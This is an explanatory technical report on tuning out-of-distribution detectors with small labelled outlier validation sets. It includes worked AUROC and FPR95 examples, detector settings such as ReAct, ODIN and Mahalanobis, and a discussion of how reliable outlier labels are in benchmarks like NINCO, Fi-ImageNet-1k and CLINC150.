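# Using small labelled outlier validation sets to tune out-of-distribution detectors

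## What an out-of-distribution detector is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes, because a standard classifier has no output for "none of these" and a detector adds one. Most detectors have settings that a user must choose, usually by trying several options on a small set of inputs already labelled as out-of-distribution, but the settings that work best on that set may not work best in use.

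A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs can only divide its probability between "cat" and "dog", even when shown a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it may put nearly all of that probability on one animal if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured this kind of misplaced confidence in a classifier of handwritten digits. Its top digit had an average probability of 92% on letters in printed typefaces and 91% on random noise. They attribute much of this overconfidence to the softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's raw class scores (its logits) into probabilities that sum to one. The softmax uses exponentials, so a modest lead in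 the logits becomes a large lead in probability.

An in-distribution (ID) sample is an input of the kind the model learned to handle. Any other input is an outlier, or out-of-distribution (OOD) sample. For classifiers, the distinction usually depends on the list of classes the model was trained to recognise. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts an image as an outlier when its true class is not on that list. For an animal classifier, a blurry photograph of a dog is therefore still an ID sample, while a sharp photograph of a car is an outlier.

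A detector gives each input a score, and in this report a higher score means the input is more outlier-like. Many papers use the opposite convention, so their formulas need a sign change. The detector flags any input that scores above a threshold. One can set the threshold using only ID samples, by choosing the value that 95% of them score below, which fixes the false alarm rate at 5%. But one cannot tell from ID samples how many outliers the detector misses, and without that number one cannot say which of two detectors is better.

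### Post-hoc detectors and outlier-aware training

A post-hoc detector computes its score from a trained model without changing it. The oldest common one is Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability, which treats an input as an outlier if the classifier's top class has a low probability. The score is one minus that probability, so higher scores indicate outliers. This can work despite the classifier's confident mistakes on letters and noise, because outliers only need to have lower top probabilities than ID samples on the whole. In the digit experiment, a random digit had a higher top probability than a random typeface letter about 85% of the time. Another simple score uses features instead of probabilities. Features are the numbers that a neural network computes just before its last layer assigns a class. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming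 and colleagues (2022) store the features of every training image, scaled to the same length. A new image's score is the distance from its features to the k-th nearest stored ones, where the user chooses k.

Outlier-aware training changes the model itself. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned classifiers on their usual data together with a large, varied collection of images from outside the classes, rewarding them for giving every class equal probability on the outside images. The cues learned this way carried over fairly well to other kinds of outliers. For example, a classifier of house numbers trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could detect emojis and letters from street signs. The method requires retraining and can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one classifier of small photographs with outlier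 exposure and one without, and the exposed model lost over 10% in accuracy on altered images of its own classes.

### AUROC and FPR95 by hand

Suppose a detector based on the maximum softmax probability gives five ID samples the scores 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45, and five outliers the scores 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.85. The two sets of scores overlap, as they nearly always do.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ID sample. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the fraction of outliers detected against the fraction of ID samples wrongly flagged at every threshold, but AUROC can be computed without drawing it. With five outliers and five ID samples, for example, AUROC is the number of pairs in which the outlier scores higher, divided by the 25 possible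 pairs.

| Outlier's score | ID scores below it | Accepted at threshold 0.45? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 | yes |
| 0.30 | 4 | yes |
| 0.40 | 4 | yes |
| 0.60 | 5 | no |
| 0.85 | 5 | no |

The middle column adds up to 21, so the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. (A tie would count as half a pair, by the definition in *In or Out?* (2023).)

FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID samples. Lower is better. With five ID samples, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold is the highest ID score, 0.45. Three of the five outliers score below it, so FPR95 is 60%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still miss most outliers at the threshold a user would set. FPR95 also depends on very few samples. If the ID image at 0.45 had scored 0.25 instead, the threshold would drop to 0.25 and the detector would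 accept only one outlier. FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 0.84 to 0.92.

FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", and the name is easy to misread. A newcomer who thinks of the detector as an alarm will take "false positive" to mean a false alarm. In the definition above, the positives are the ID samples, so a false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts as ID. Part of the literature instead treats outliers as the positives, and FPR95 then means the share of ID samples flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the ten scores above, catching all five outliers means flagging everything from 0.15 upwards, which includes two of the five ID samples, so FPR95 is 40% rather than the 60% given by the first definition.

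Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that papers report these two different quantities under one name. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) adds that studies cite one another while switching between the two without notice. The confusion persists in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, which defines outliers as the positive class but then sets the threshold so that 95% of the ID data pass. Read literally, that definition would give every detector a false positive rate of 5%. AUROC avoids this problem because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves it unchanged, so it is safer to compare across papers.

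AUROC also has a weakness, because it averages over all thresholds while a deployed detector runs at only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax probability, on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. ODIN's AUROC against images of house numbers was 0.90. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 51% of the house numbers.

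Neither measure depends on how rare outliers are. If one input in a thousand is an outlier, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID samples raises about fifty false alarms for each outlier, even when FPR95 is zero.

### Near and far outliers

Near outliers resemble the training classes, while far outliers are obviously different from them. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate this with a classifier for CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes cover animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. Images of house numbers are far outliers for this classifier, and CIFAR-10 images are near outliers because they also show animals and vehicles, but from other classes. Detectors of the time reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on the house numbers but only about 0.85 on CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 score to 0.96 by starting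 from a large pre-trained model, and scored about 0.96 when they did the task themselves.

Even with better models, detectors still do much worse on some outlier sets than on others. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found 655 mislabelled pictures in the validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, that belong to none of those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, under the label "electric ray". With one strong classifier, the lowest FPR95 among 21 post-hoc detectors was 1.2% on a set of plant photographs and 65.0% on these mislabelled pictures. The best detector was chosen separately for each set, so a user who had to pick one of the 21 beforehand could at most have equalled these figures.

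Li and colleagues suggest that near outliers are hard to detect because training only encourages a classifier to learn features that separate its own classes. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped with the cats', and a detector that measured distance from the training features got an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty fail for a different reason, which is that they measure uncertainty about which label fits rather than whether any label fits. An ImageNet photograph containing objects from two of the dataset's classes can therefore get an uncertain prediction even though it is an ID sample.

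The definitions of "near" and "far" vary between studies and datasets. For the CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues grouped outliers by content. ImageNet's classes are too diverse for that, so they called a set near if its outliers were hard to detect, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still groups ImageNet outliers this way. The finding that near outliers are harder to detect is therefore true by definition on ImageNet. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) replaces judgement with distances between datasets, measured with the image-and-text model CLIP. It puts house numbers at a middle distance from CIFAR-10, whereas the usual grouping puts them far away. Far outliers are also not always easier to detect with a given score. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, Zhang and colleagues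 found that the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.80 on the near group and 0.78 on the far group.

### Training, validation and test data

No detector is best everywhere, so users have to choose one. Zhang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance beat maximum softmax probability on near outliers for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.88, but did worse on ImageNet, with 0.71 against 0.76. The best choice can also depend on how the network was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks that shared one design and one training set and differed only in the training recipe. They found that no detector was best for all of them.

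Practitioners make such choices by splitting the data three ways. They train the model on the training data, compare candidates on the validation data, and measure the chosen one on test data that played no part in the choice. For a detector, the validation and test data must each include both in-distribution samples and outliers. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train on 50,000 images and divide the remaining 10,000 into 1,000 for validation and 9,000 for testing. Their validation outliers are another 1,000 images, from 20 classes of a different dataset, and none of those classes appears among the test outliers. Outlier-aware training needs a further set of outliers, whose classes must not overlap those of the test outliers either. Keeping the test outliers separate is a fairly recent practice. Several well-known earlier detectors were tuned on the test outliers themselves, so their published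 results overstate their performance.

The split works well for ID samples because a random slice of the data resembles the rest and, as long as the model's job stays the same, future inputs too. Krumpl and colleagues define outliers as everything outside the range of the training distribution, which includes sensor faults, unlisted fish and scanned tax forms in unknown proportions. A user can collect some outliers but cannot draw a random sample of future ones. According to *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's research laboratory, this variety is why a plain classifier of "normal" against "outlier" tends to work badly, and why people more often use their labelled outliers to adjust an existing detector.

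Li and colleagues give a small example of how the plain classifier fails. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third class, "outlier", made up of cups and skyscrapers. The network rejected bottles and cans, which look something like cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to any outlier in its training data.

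## What there is to tune and how labelled outliers are used

Some detectors use labelled outliers only to choose one parameter value from a short list, while others use them to fit part of the detector.

### The tuning loop

Tuning on labelled outliers usually goes as follows.

1. List the candidates. These can be several values of one setting, several combinations of settings, or several detectors.
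2. Run every candidate on the validation data, which contains both ID samples and labelled outliers, and record the scores.
3. Compute each candidate's AUROC or FPR95 from its scores.
4. Keep the candidate with the best result.
5. Measure the winner once on the separate test data.

The test result is the one to report. The chosen configuration's validation result is usually too good, because the user chose that configuration for its high validation result. A user who changes a setting after seeing the test result is using the test data as validation data.

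This procedure can cover three decisions. One is the threshold, which users normally set from ID samples alone. They have to set it after tuning, because changing the detector's settings changes all the scores, and the old threshold no longer lets 95% of ID samples through.

Another decision is which settings to use for a given detector. This usually can't be decided from ID samples alone, because a setting that lowers their scores may lower the scores of outliers just as much.

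The remaining decision is which detector to use. AUROC can compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But the number of candidates grows quickly. Krumpl and colleagues compared 21 post-hoc detectors and searched over settings for eight of them. Those eight account for 82 candidates, and the 13 detectors with nothing to search bring the total to 95. Choosing the best combination of detector and settings would mean ranking all 95 on one validation set.

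Before making any of these choices, Zhang and colleagues also use validation outliers to decide which of the network copies saved during training to keep.

### Detectors with one setting

The maximum softmax probability has no settings to tune, and some researchers consider this an advantage worth designing for. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2019) argue that tuning on outliers commonly makes a detector look better than it is, and they propose a way of training classifiers whose detection score needs no tuning afterwards.

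The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) scores an image by its distance to its k-th nearest training image, and k is its only setting. If k is very small, a single odd training image can make an outlier look familiar, while a very large k may mean that the k-th neighbour of an ordinary image belongs to another class. Krumpl and colleagues tried five values between 50 and 1,000. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) searched all whole numbers from 1 to 500.

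ReAct also has one setting, but it works by changing the features before the network's last layer uses them. Its inventors had noticed that outliers often produce a few unusually large feature values, or activations. ReAct cuts every activation z down to a ceiling τ:

ReAct(z) = min(z, τ)

The last layer then computes the logits from the clipped features, and the detector turns these logits into an energy score:

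energy = −log Σ_i exp(logit_i)

The energy is low when at least one class has a large logit, so a high energy indicates an outlier. ReAct clips nothing if τ is very high, but if τ is very low, it removes the differences between ID samples and outliers along with the unusual activations.

ASH, by contrast, keeps an image's largest activations and sets those below the percentile p, its only setting, to zero. Mondal and colleagues tested a variant called ASH-B, which also gives all the remaining activations the same value, based on how strong the image's activations were overall.

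### Tuning ReAct by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the logit of an image's top class is the sum of two features. For simplicity, the score is minus this logit, which is close to the energy when one class is well ahead, so an image with a low logit looks like an outlier. The validation set has four ID images and four outliers, and the candidates are no clipping and clipping at 5, 3 or 1.

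| Image | Activations | Logit without clipping | τ = 5 | τ = 3 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 3 and 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| ID 2 | 4 and 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| ID 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| ID 4 | 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Outlier 1 | 8 and 0 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Outlier 2 | 6 and 1 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Outlier 3 | 4 and 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Outlier 4 | 2 and 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
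| **FPR95** | | 75% | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Without clipping, outlier 1 has the highest logit in the set, and all of it comes from one activation of 8. A ceiling of 3 cuts that logit to 3. ID 1 keeps its logit of 6 because it comes from two moderate activations. A ceiling of 1 gives all four ID images the same logit as two of the outliers, so the detector can no longer separate them from those two.

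At τ = 3, the outlier has the lower logit in 15 of the 16 pairs and ties in one (outlier 2 with ID 3), so the AUROC is 15.5/16, or 0.97. Choosing by FPR95 gives the same ceiling here, but FPR95 is equal for no clipping and a ceiling of 5, because the detector accepts three of the four outliers in both cases.

The user keeps τ = 3, sets the threshold from a larger collection of ID images, and runs the detector on the test data. If the AUROC there is 0.88, that is the result to report, because the 0.97 was used only to choose τ.

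### ODIN

ODIN adds two settings to the maximum softmax probability. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced it in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and their way of tuning it set a pattern for later work. One setting is the temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax. If f_i(x) is the logit of class i for image x, then the probability of that class becomes

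S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T)

With T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. The other setting, ε, is the size of a small change to the image. ODIN moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the probability of the top class:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log S_top(x; T))

The gradient measures how the log-probability changes with each pixel. The classifier then processes the altered image x′, and the outlier score is 1 − S_top(x′; T).

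Liang and colleagues explain the effect of temperature by showing that, when T is large, the top probability depends on two quantities. The first is the average gap between the top logit and the others, which tends to be bigger for ID images and so helps detection. The second is how much the other logits differ among themselves. This spread also tends to be larger for ID images, since a picture of a dog gets a fairly high logit for "cat" and a low one for "truck", but it lowers the top probability and so makes detection harder. Raising T shrinks the effect of the spread relative to that of the gap. Beyond about T = 100, the spread has so little relative effect that raising T further hardly changes the results.

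The pixel change works because the gradient is usually larger for ID images, so the same ε raises their top probability more and separates them from outliers that started with a similar score. The value of ε needs more careful tuning than the temperature, because detection gets worse again when ε is too large.

Liang and colleagues considered ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 0.004, giving 210 possible combinations. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 random images, picked the settings with the lowest FPR95 on them, and tested on the remaining images. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), half of each validation set was ID samples, and each outlier dataset got its own ε. A detector in use has to run with one ε, because nobody knows in advance which dataset the next outlier will come from.

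ODIN's gains over the maximum softmax probability were large on some outliers and small on others. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on patches cropped from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, ODIN lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues also trained networks on 80 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as very near outliers. On these, ODIN lowered FPR95 by only two to four percentage points across the three networks they tried, leaving it at about 80%.

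They also reported that the choice of tuning outliers did not seem to matter, but Mondal and colleagues later found that it can change which detector performs best.

### Larger searches and fitted weights

VRA extends ReAct from one setting to three. It removes small activations, raises middling ones and clips large ones. In the version that Mondal and colleagues describe, an activation z becomes

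- 0 if z is below α,
- z + γ if z lies between α and β,
- β if z is above β.

They search for α and β as percentiles of the activations that ID samples produce, so that the candidates make sense for whichever network they are using. PLF generalises further, to any shape made of three straight lines. Two of its seven settings determine where the lines meet, two determine slopes, and three determine heights.

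Trying every combination becomes impractical as the number of settings grows. With five values per setting, there are 5 candidates for ReAct, 125 for VRA and 78,125 for PLF. Mondal and colleagues therefore use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how AUROC depends on the settings and uses it to choose which combination to try next. This saves computing time but adds no information to the validation set, and a more flexible shape can more easily overfit the particular outliers in that set.

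The Mahalanobis detector goes a step further and uses the labels to fit weights. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) presented it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Its basic form needs no outliers. From the training data one computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c, along with a covariance matrix C, shared by all classes, that describes how features vary around their class mean. The score of an image with features f(x) is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

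M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more if ID features rarely vary in that direction.

Lee and colleagues then made two additions that need tuning. Like ODIN, they alter the image slightly before scoring it, this time in the direction that brings it closer to its nearest class, and the size of the change is again a setting ε. They also compute a distance M_ℓ at every layer ℓ of the network, because early layers sometimes separate outliers better than the last one does. The final score is a weighted sum:

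score(x) = Σ_ℓ w_ℓ · M_ℓ(x)

The weights w_ℓ come from logistic regression, a standard method for finding the weights that best separate two labelled groups, here ID images and outliers from the validation set. A layer that does not help separate them gets a weight near zero. According to Lee and Kang (2026) in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, this procedure produces a different set of weights for each outlier dataset.

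These additions account for most of the detector's success. Lee and colleagues tested each part with a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers as outliers. Their results are below, expressed as FPR95.

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis with altered images | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis with weighted layers | 8.6% |
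| Mahalanobis with both | 3.6% |

The basic Mahalanobis detector performs far worse than ODIN, but either addition alone puts it ahead. So which method ranks higher depends on how much each is tuned.

Fitting weights on one kind of outlier is risky because logistic regression uses whatever separates the two groups it receives. If every outlier is a house number, the weights may end up detecting house numbers. Lee and Kang point out that testing on new images from the same dataset cannot reveal this problem, because a house-number detector does very well on more house numbers. Lee and colleagues themselves objected that outliers for tuning are often unavailable, and they also tried tuning their detector without any.

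### The OpenOOD validation split

OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, gives every detector the same validation data, so that researchers no longer tune separately for each test set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the validation outliers come from TinyImageNet. For ImageNet, the benchmark uses 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied set of web photographs, and 5,000 ID images. It tests each post-hoc detector using the setting with the highest validation AUROC.

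Both sources also appear in the test suite, as Lee and Kang note. Other TinyImageNet pictures form one of the six outlier test sets for each CIFAR benchmark, and other OpenImage-O pictures form one of the five for ImageNet. Keeping the validation and test classes separate rules out the most direct kind of leak, but pictures from one source can still resemble each other in ways unrelated to class, such as how they were selected, cropped and resized. A setting tuned on some TinyImageNet pictures may therefore suit TinyImageNet pictures in general.

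The results on TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O are therefore weaker evidence about unfamiliar outliers than the results on the other test sets, but the benchmark averages them together. TinyImageNet makes up half of the near-outlier average for CIFAR, and OpenImage-O makes up a third of the far-outlier average for ImageNet. The individual results on the other test sets are a better guide to how a tuned detector handles a new source. For a detector with a single tuned number, the overlap may make almost no difference, since Lee and Kang found almost no advantage from it in that case.

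Another limitation of the split is that TinyImageNet belongs to the near group for CIFAR, but OpenImage-O belongs to the far group for ImageNet. Anyone who tunes on the ImageNet split therefore chooses settings without seeing any near outliers, which are the ones detectors most often miss.

The table below gives AUROC on near outliers for detectors tuned on these splits. The figures for VRA and PLF come from Mondal and colleagues, and the rest come from Zhang and colleagues.

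| Detector | Tuned settings | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| KNN | 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| ASH | 1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| ODIN | 2 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

Detectors with more settings are not reliably better. KNN is best on CIFAR-10 and ASH is best on ImageNet, and each has only one setting. Choosing the wrong detector can also make detection much worse. On CIFAR-10, ASH with its tuned percentile scores 0.13 below the untuned maximum softmax probability.

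ODIN also performs worse than the maximum softmax probability on both benchmarks, although it outperformed it on every outlier dataset in its original paper. The change in tuning is one possible reason, but Zhang and colleagues also used different networks and test sets. They left out the resized TinyImageNet images that Liang and colleagues had used, because visible artefacts made those images too easy to detect.

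### Why each network needs its own settings

A setting that works for one network may not work for another, even if both have the same design and training images. A ReAct ceiling of 3 is only sensible if the network's activations are usually around 3, and their size depends on the training procedure. Setting the ceiling as a percentile instead of a fixed number corrects for differences in scale, but not for differences in the shape of the distribution, such as when one network has far more activations close to zero.

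Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, all trained on ImageNet. The training recipes included the original one, adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it, and many kinds of image augmentation. They tested the detectors on eight outlier sets, ranging from near outliers to handwritten digits and synthetic images. Published default settings usually suit the original recipe, so they searched for new settings using a validation set of ID samples and outliers. For ReAct, for example, they tried six percentiles between 70 and 99.

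Even so, many detectors did well with some networks and poorly with others. In an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in AUROC among their possible causes, the category of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, more than either the network or the detector by itself. Without the near outliers, which were hard for every detector, the pairing's share rose to 33%. Since these detectors already had newly chosen settings, a user cannot expect tuning alone to fix a bad match and may have to change the detector.

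A plausible cause of the mismatches is that ReAct and SCALE, a relative of ASH, depend on the pattern of activations that the original training recipe produces. Some modern recipes blend training images, which improves accuracy but also squeezes the features into a smaller range and leaves more of them near zero. SCALE still had the best average rank of the 21 detectors, at 5.15, but about four others beat it on a typical network. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, came second with 6.54 and was much steadier, with an AUROC on average only 1.7 percentage points lower than with the original network.

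Classification accuracy, which anyone can measure without outliers, does not help much with the choice. Among networks less accurate than the original, which classifies 76% of ImageNet images correctly, the more accurate ones tended to be better at detection (rank correlation 0.38). Among networks at least as accurate as the original, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08).

Krumpl and colleagues consider the top detectors on published benchmarks a reasonable choice for networks trained with the original recipe. If the recipe has been heavily modified, they recommend detectors that rely on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN and GRAM. Alternatively, they suggest comparing detectors on the network itself, which requires labelled outliers.

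## How outliers are found and labelled, and how reliable the labels are

Labelled outliers usually come from other datasets, from images left over when researchers relabel a dataset, from inputs to a system already in use, or from rare cases that experts can name in advance.

The easiest way to get labelled outliers is to take them from another dataset. For an ImageNet classifier, a user might label every image in a plant or scenery dataset as an outlier, assuming that its classes do not overlap with ImageNet's. Often nobody checks the images individually. The two datasets may also differ in resolution, framing or style, and a detector can then separate them without using any information about their classes.

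Leftover images went through the same collection process as the ID samples, so these differences are much smaller. ImageNet has leftovers partly because of how its creators labelled it. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators saw each image with one proposed label and confirmed or rejected it, rather than choosing among all the classes. An annotator who does not know fish can easily accept "electric ray" for a Denison barb. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) notes that several relabelling projects had found images with no correct label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that 3.8% contained no object from the 1,000 classes.

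Inputs from a running system are closest to what the detector will face. They can differ from the training data in many ways. Li and colleagues mention scans from other hospitals' machines, roads in other cities and speech in other accents. But most of these inputs are ordinary, so annotators have to look through many to find a few outliers.

Experts can also supply outliers they know about. A hospital whose X-ray classifier covers five diseases could take images of a sixth from its archive, with the diagnoses attached. These labels can be very reliable, but they only cover outliers that somebody thought of.

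### The labelling rule

Whether an image is an outlier depends on a rule, which the user should write down before labelling starts. OpenOOD uses a new-class rule, under which an image is an outlier only if its true class is not one of the training classes. Under a changed-conditions rule, an image is an outlier if it was taken in conditions unlike those of the training images, whatever it shows. Under an intended-use rule, it is an outlier if the system's owners did not intend the system to handle it.

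These rules can disagree about the same image. Suppose a clinic photographs patients of all ages with its own camera and trains a classifier on the pictures to tell harmless moles from melanomas. It then approves the classifier only for moles on adults, but for pictures from any camera.

| Image | New class | Changed conditions | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult's mole, phone camera | ID | outlier | ID |
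| Child's mole, clinic camera | ID | ID | outlier |
| Adult's wart, clinic camera | outlier | ID | outlier |

Benchmarks also mix these rules. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both ImageNet-OOD, which contains classes that ImageNet lacks, and ImageNet-A, which contains ImageNet classes in images unlike the training data. Under a new-class rule, every ImageNet-A image is an ID sample. Someone who tunes on ImageNet-A to catch new classes will therefore choose settings that reject images the classifier could have labelled correctly.

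A new-class rule does not specify which objects in an image count. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the labels depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out on first viewing. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein use a stricter rule for NINCO, the outlier set they present in *In or Out?*. Under their rule, an image is an outlier only if it contains no ImageNet object, even in the background. A photograph of an animal outside the ImageNet classes with a tiny sock in one corner has no ImageNet label under the looser rule, but is an ID sample under the stricter one because "sock" is an ImageNet class.

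The rule also has to define what each class name means. ImageNet's orangutan class lists several names, including the Latin name of the Bornean species. Bitterwolf and colleagues count a Sumatran orangutan as ID because it fits at least one of the names. Volkov and colleagues define a class by what its images show. They point out that the class "tiger cat" in practice contains tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. An annotator who relied on a dictionary definition could label some of these animals outliers even though the classifier was trained on images of them in that class.

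### In-distribution objects in popular outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the assumption that borrowed datasets contain only outliers. They inspected 400 random images from each outlier set commonly used with ImageNet, leaving out the few unclear ones. Some of their results are below.

| Outlier set | Images containing an ImageNet object |
|---|---|
| Places (scenery) | 59.5% |
| Species (wildlife and fungi) | 57.0% |
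| SSB-hard (other classes from the full ImageNet collection) | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O (images chosen to fool a classifier) | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied web photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. The Places set contains 50 kinds of scene thought to be missing from ImageNet, but one is "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class for hay. Other images belong to a new class but include a familiar object, such as a plate in a photo of a table knife. Comparing class names can reveal overlapping classes, but it can't detect familiar objects in individual images.

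To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues chose 64 classes they judged to be outside ImageNet, more than half of them from Species, and looked at every image themselves. Because nobody can remember all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the screen showed the five that a strong classifier ranked most likely for each image. They removed an image if any ImageNet object was even partly visible, if they could not decide, or if the outlier was missing, as in pictures of animal tracks. This left 5,879 images. The labels are probably among the cleanest available, although the 64 classes were hand-picked.

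### The Fi-ImageNet-1k protocol

Rozumnyi and colleagues instead looked for outliers inside ImageNet. They started with 2,597 validation images that annotators in Volkov and colleagues' project had not given any ImageNet label. The annotators had marked 474 of these images as "none of the ImageNet classes" and 2,123 as "not sure", which they were told to prefer if they had any doubt.

For each candidate, the new annotators saw five kinds of evidence:

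- a description by the AI model GPT-5.4, which had to name either an ImageNet class or a specific alternative
- the results of a reverse image search, which could lead to the photograph's original caption
- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that an image-and-text model ranked closest to the picture
- the classes that Volkov and colleagues' annotators had often substituted for the original label.

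The labelling had three stages.

1. Two annotators who knew the ImageNet classes well judged every image separately. They could call it an outlier, ID or ambiguous. To call it an outlier, they had to name the object specifically and find no ImageNet object anywhere in the picture. "Ambiguous" covered objects they could not identify as well as empty or damaged images.
2. If the two verdicts matched, the verdict was final.
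3. If they differed, a third annotator joined the first two and they reviewed the image together. Unless all three agreed, the image became ambiguous.

The result was 655 outliers from 522 classes. In the subsampling experiment, a set of that size mostly preserved the ranking of detectors. A little over half of the outliers are closely related to their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. Others have little to do with it, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

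| Earlier mark | Outlier | ID | Ambiguous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the ImageNet classes | 205 | 197 | 72 | 474 |
| Not sure | 450 | 765 | 908 | 2,123 |
| All candidates | 655 | 962 | 980 | 2,597 |

The top row shows why leftover images need a second check. Trained annotators had said that these 474 images contained no ImageNet object, but Rozumnyi and colleagues found one in 42% of them. Part of the difference may come from the rules, because Rozumnyi and colleagues counted background objects that the earlier project told its annotators to ignore. The labels are still wrong for a user who wants outliers with no ImageNet objects, even in the background.

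The protocol is strict about disagreement, but the two annotators were not fully independent. Both saw the same AI description and the same list of similar classes, so a misleading description could lead them to the same mistake, which would become final because they agreed.

### Out-of-scope queries in CLINC150

The same problems arise with text. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) presents CLINC150, a dataset of short requests to a digital assistant that recognises 150 intents, such as transferring money or sending a text message. It has 22,500 requests that match an intent and 1,200 "out-of-scope" requests that match none, for example "how are my sports teams doing".

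Some of the out-of-scope requests came from crowd workers who were asked to write a request for a particular intent but mistakenly wrote one that fitted none of the 150 intents. Workers wrote the rest in response to prompts on topics taken from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the requests from prompts aimed at out-of-scope topics were out of scope, so labelling each request by the purpose of its prompt would have mislabelled about three in ten. Larson and colleagues say that checking the requests took expert knowledge of all 150 intents. Because workers wrote the ID and out-of-scope requests in the same way, a detector cannot rely on differences in style.

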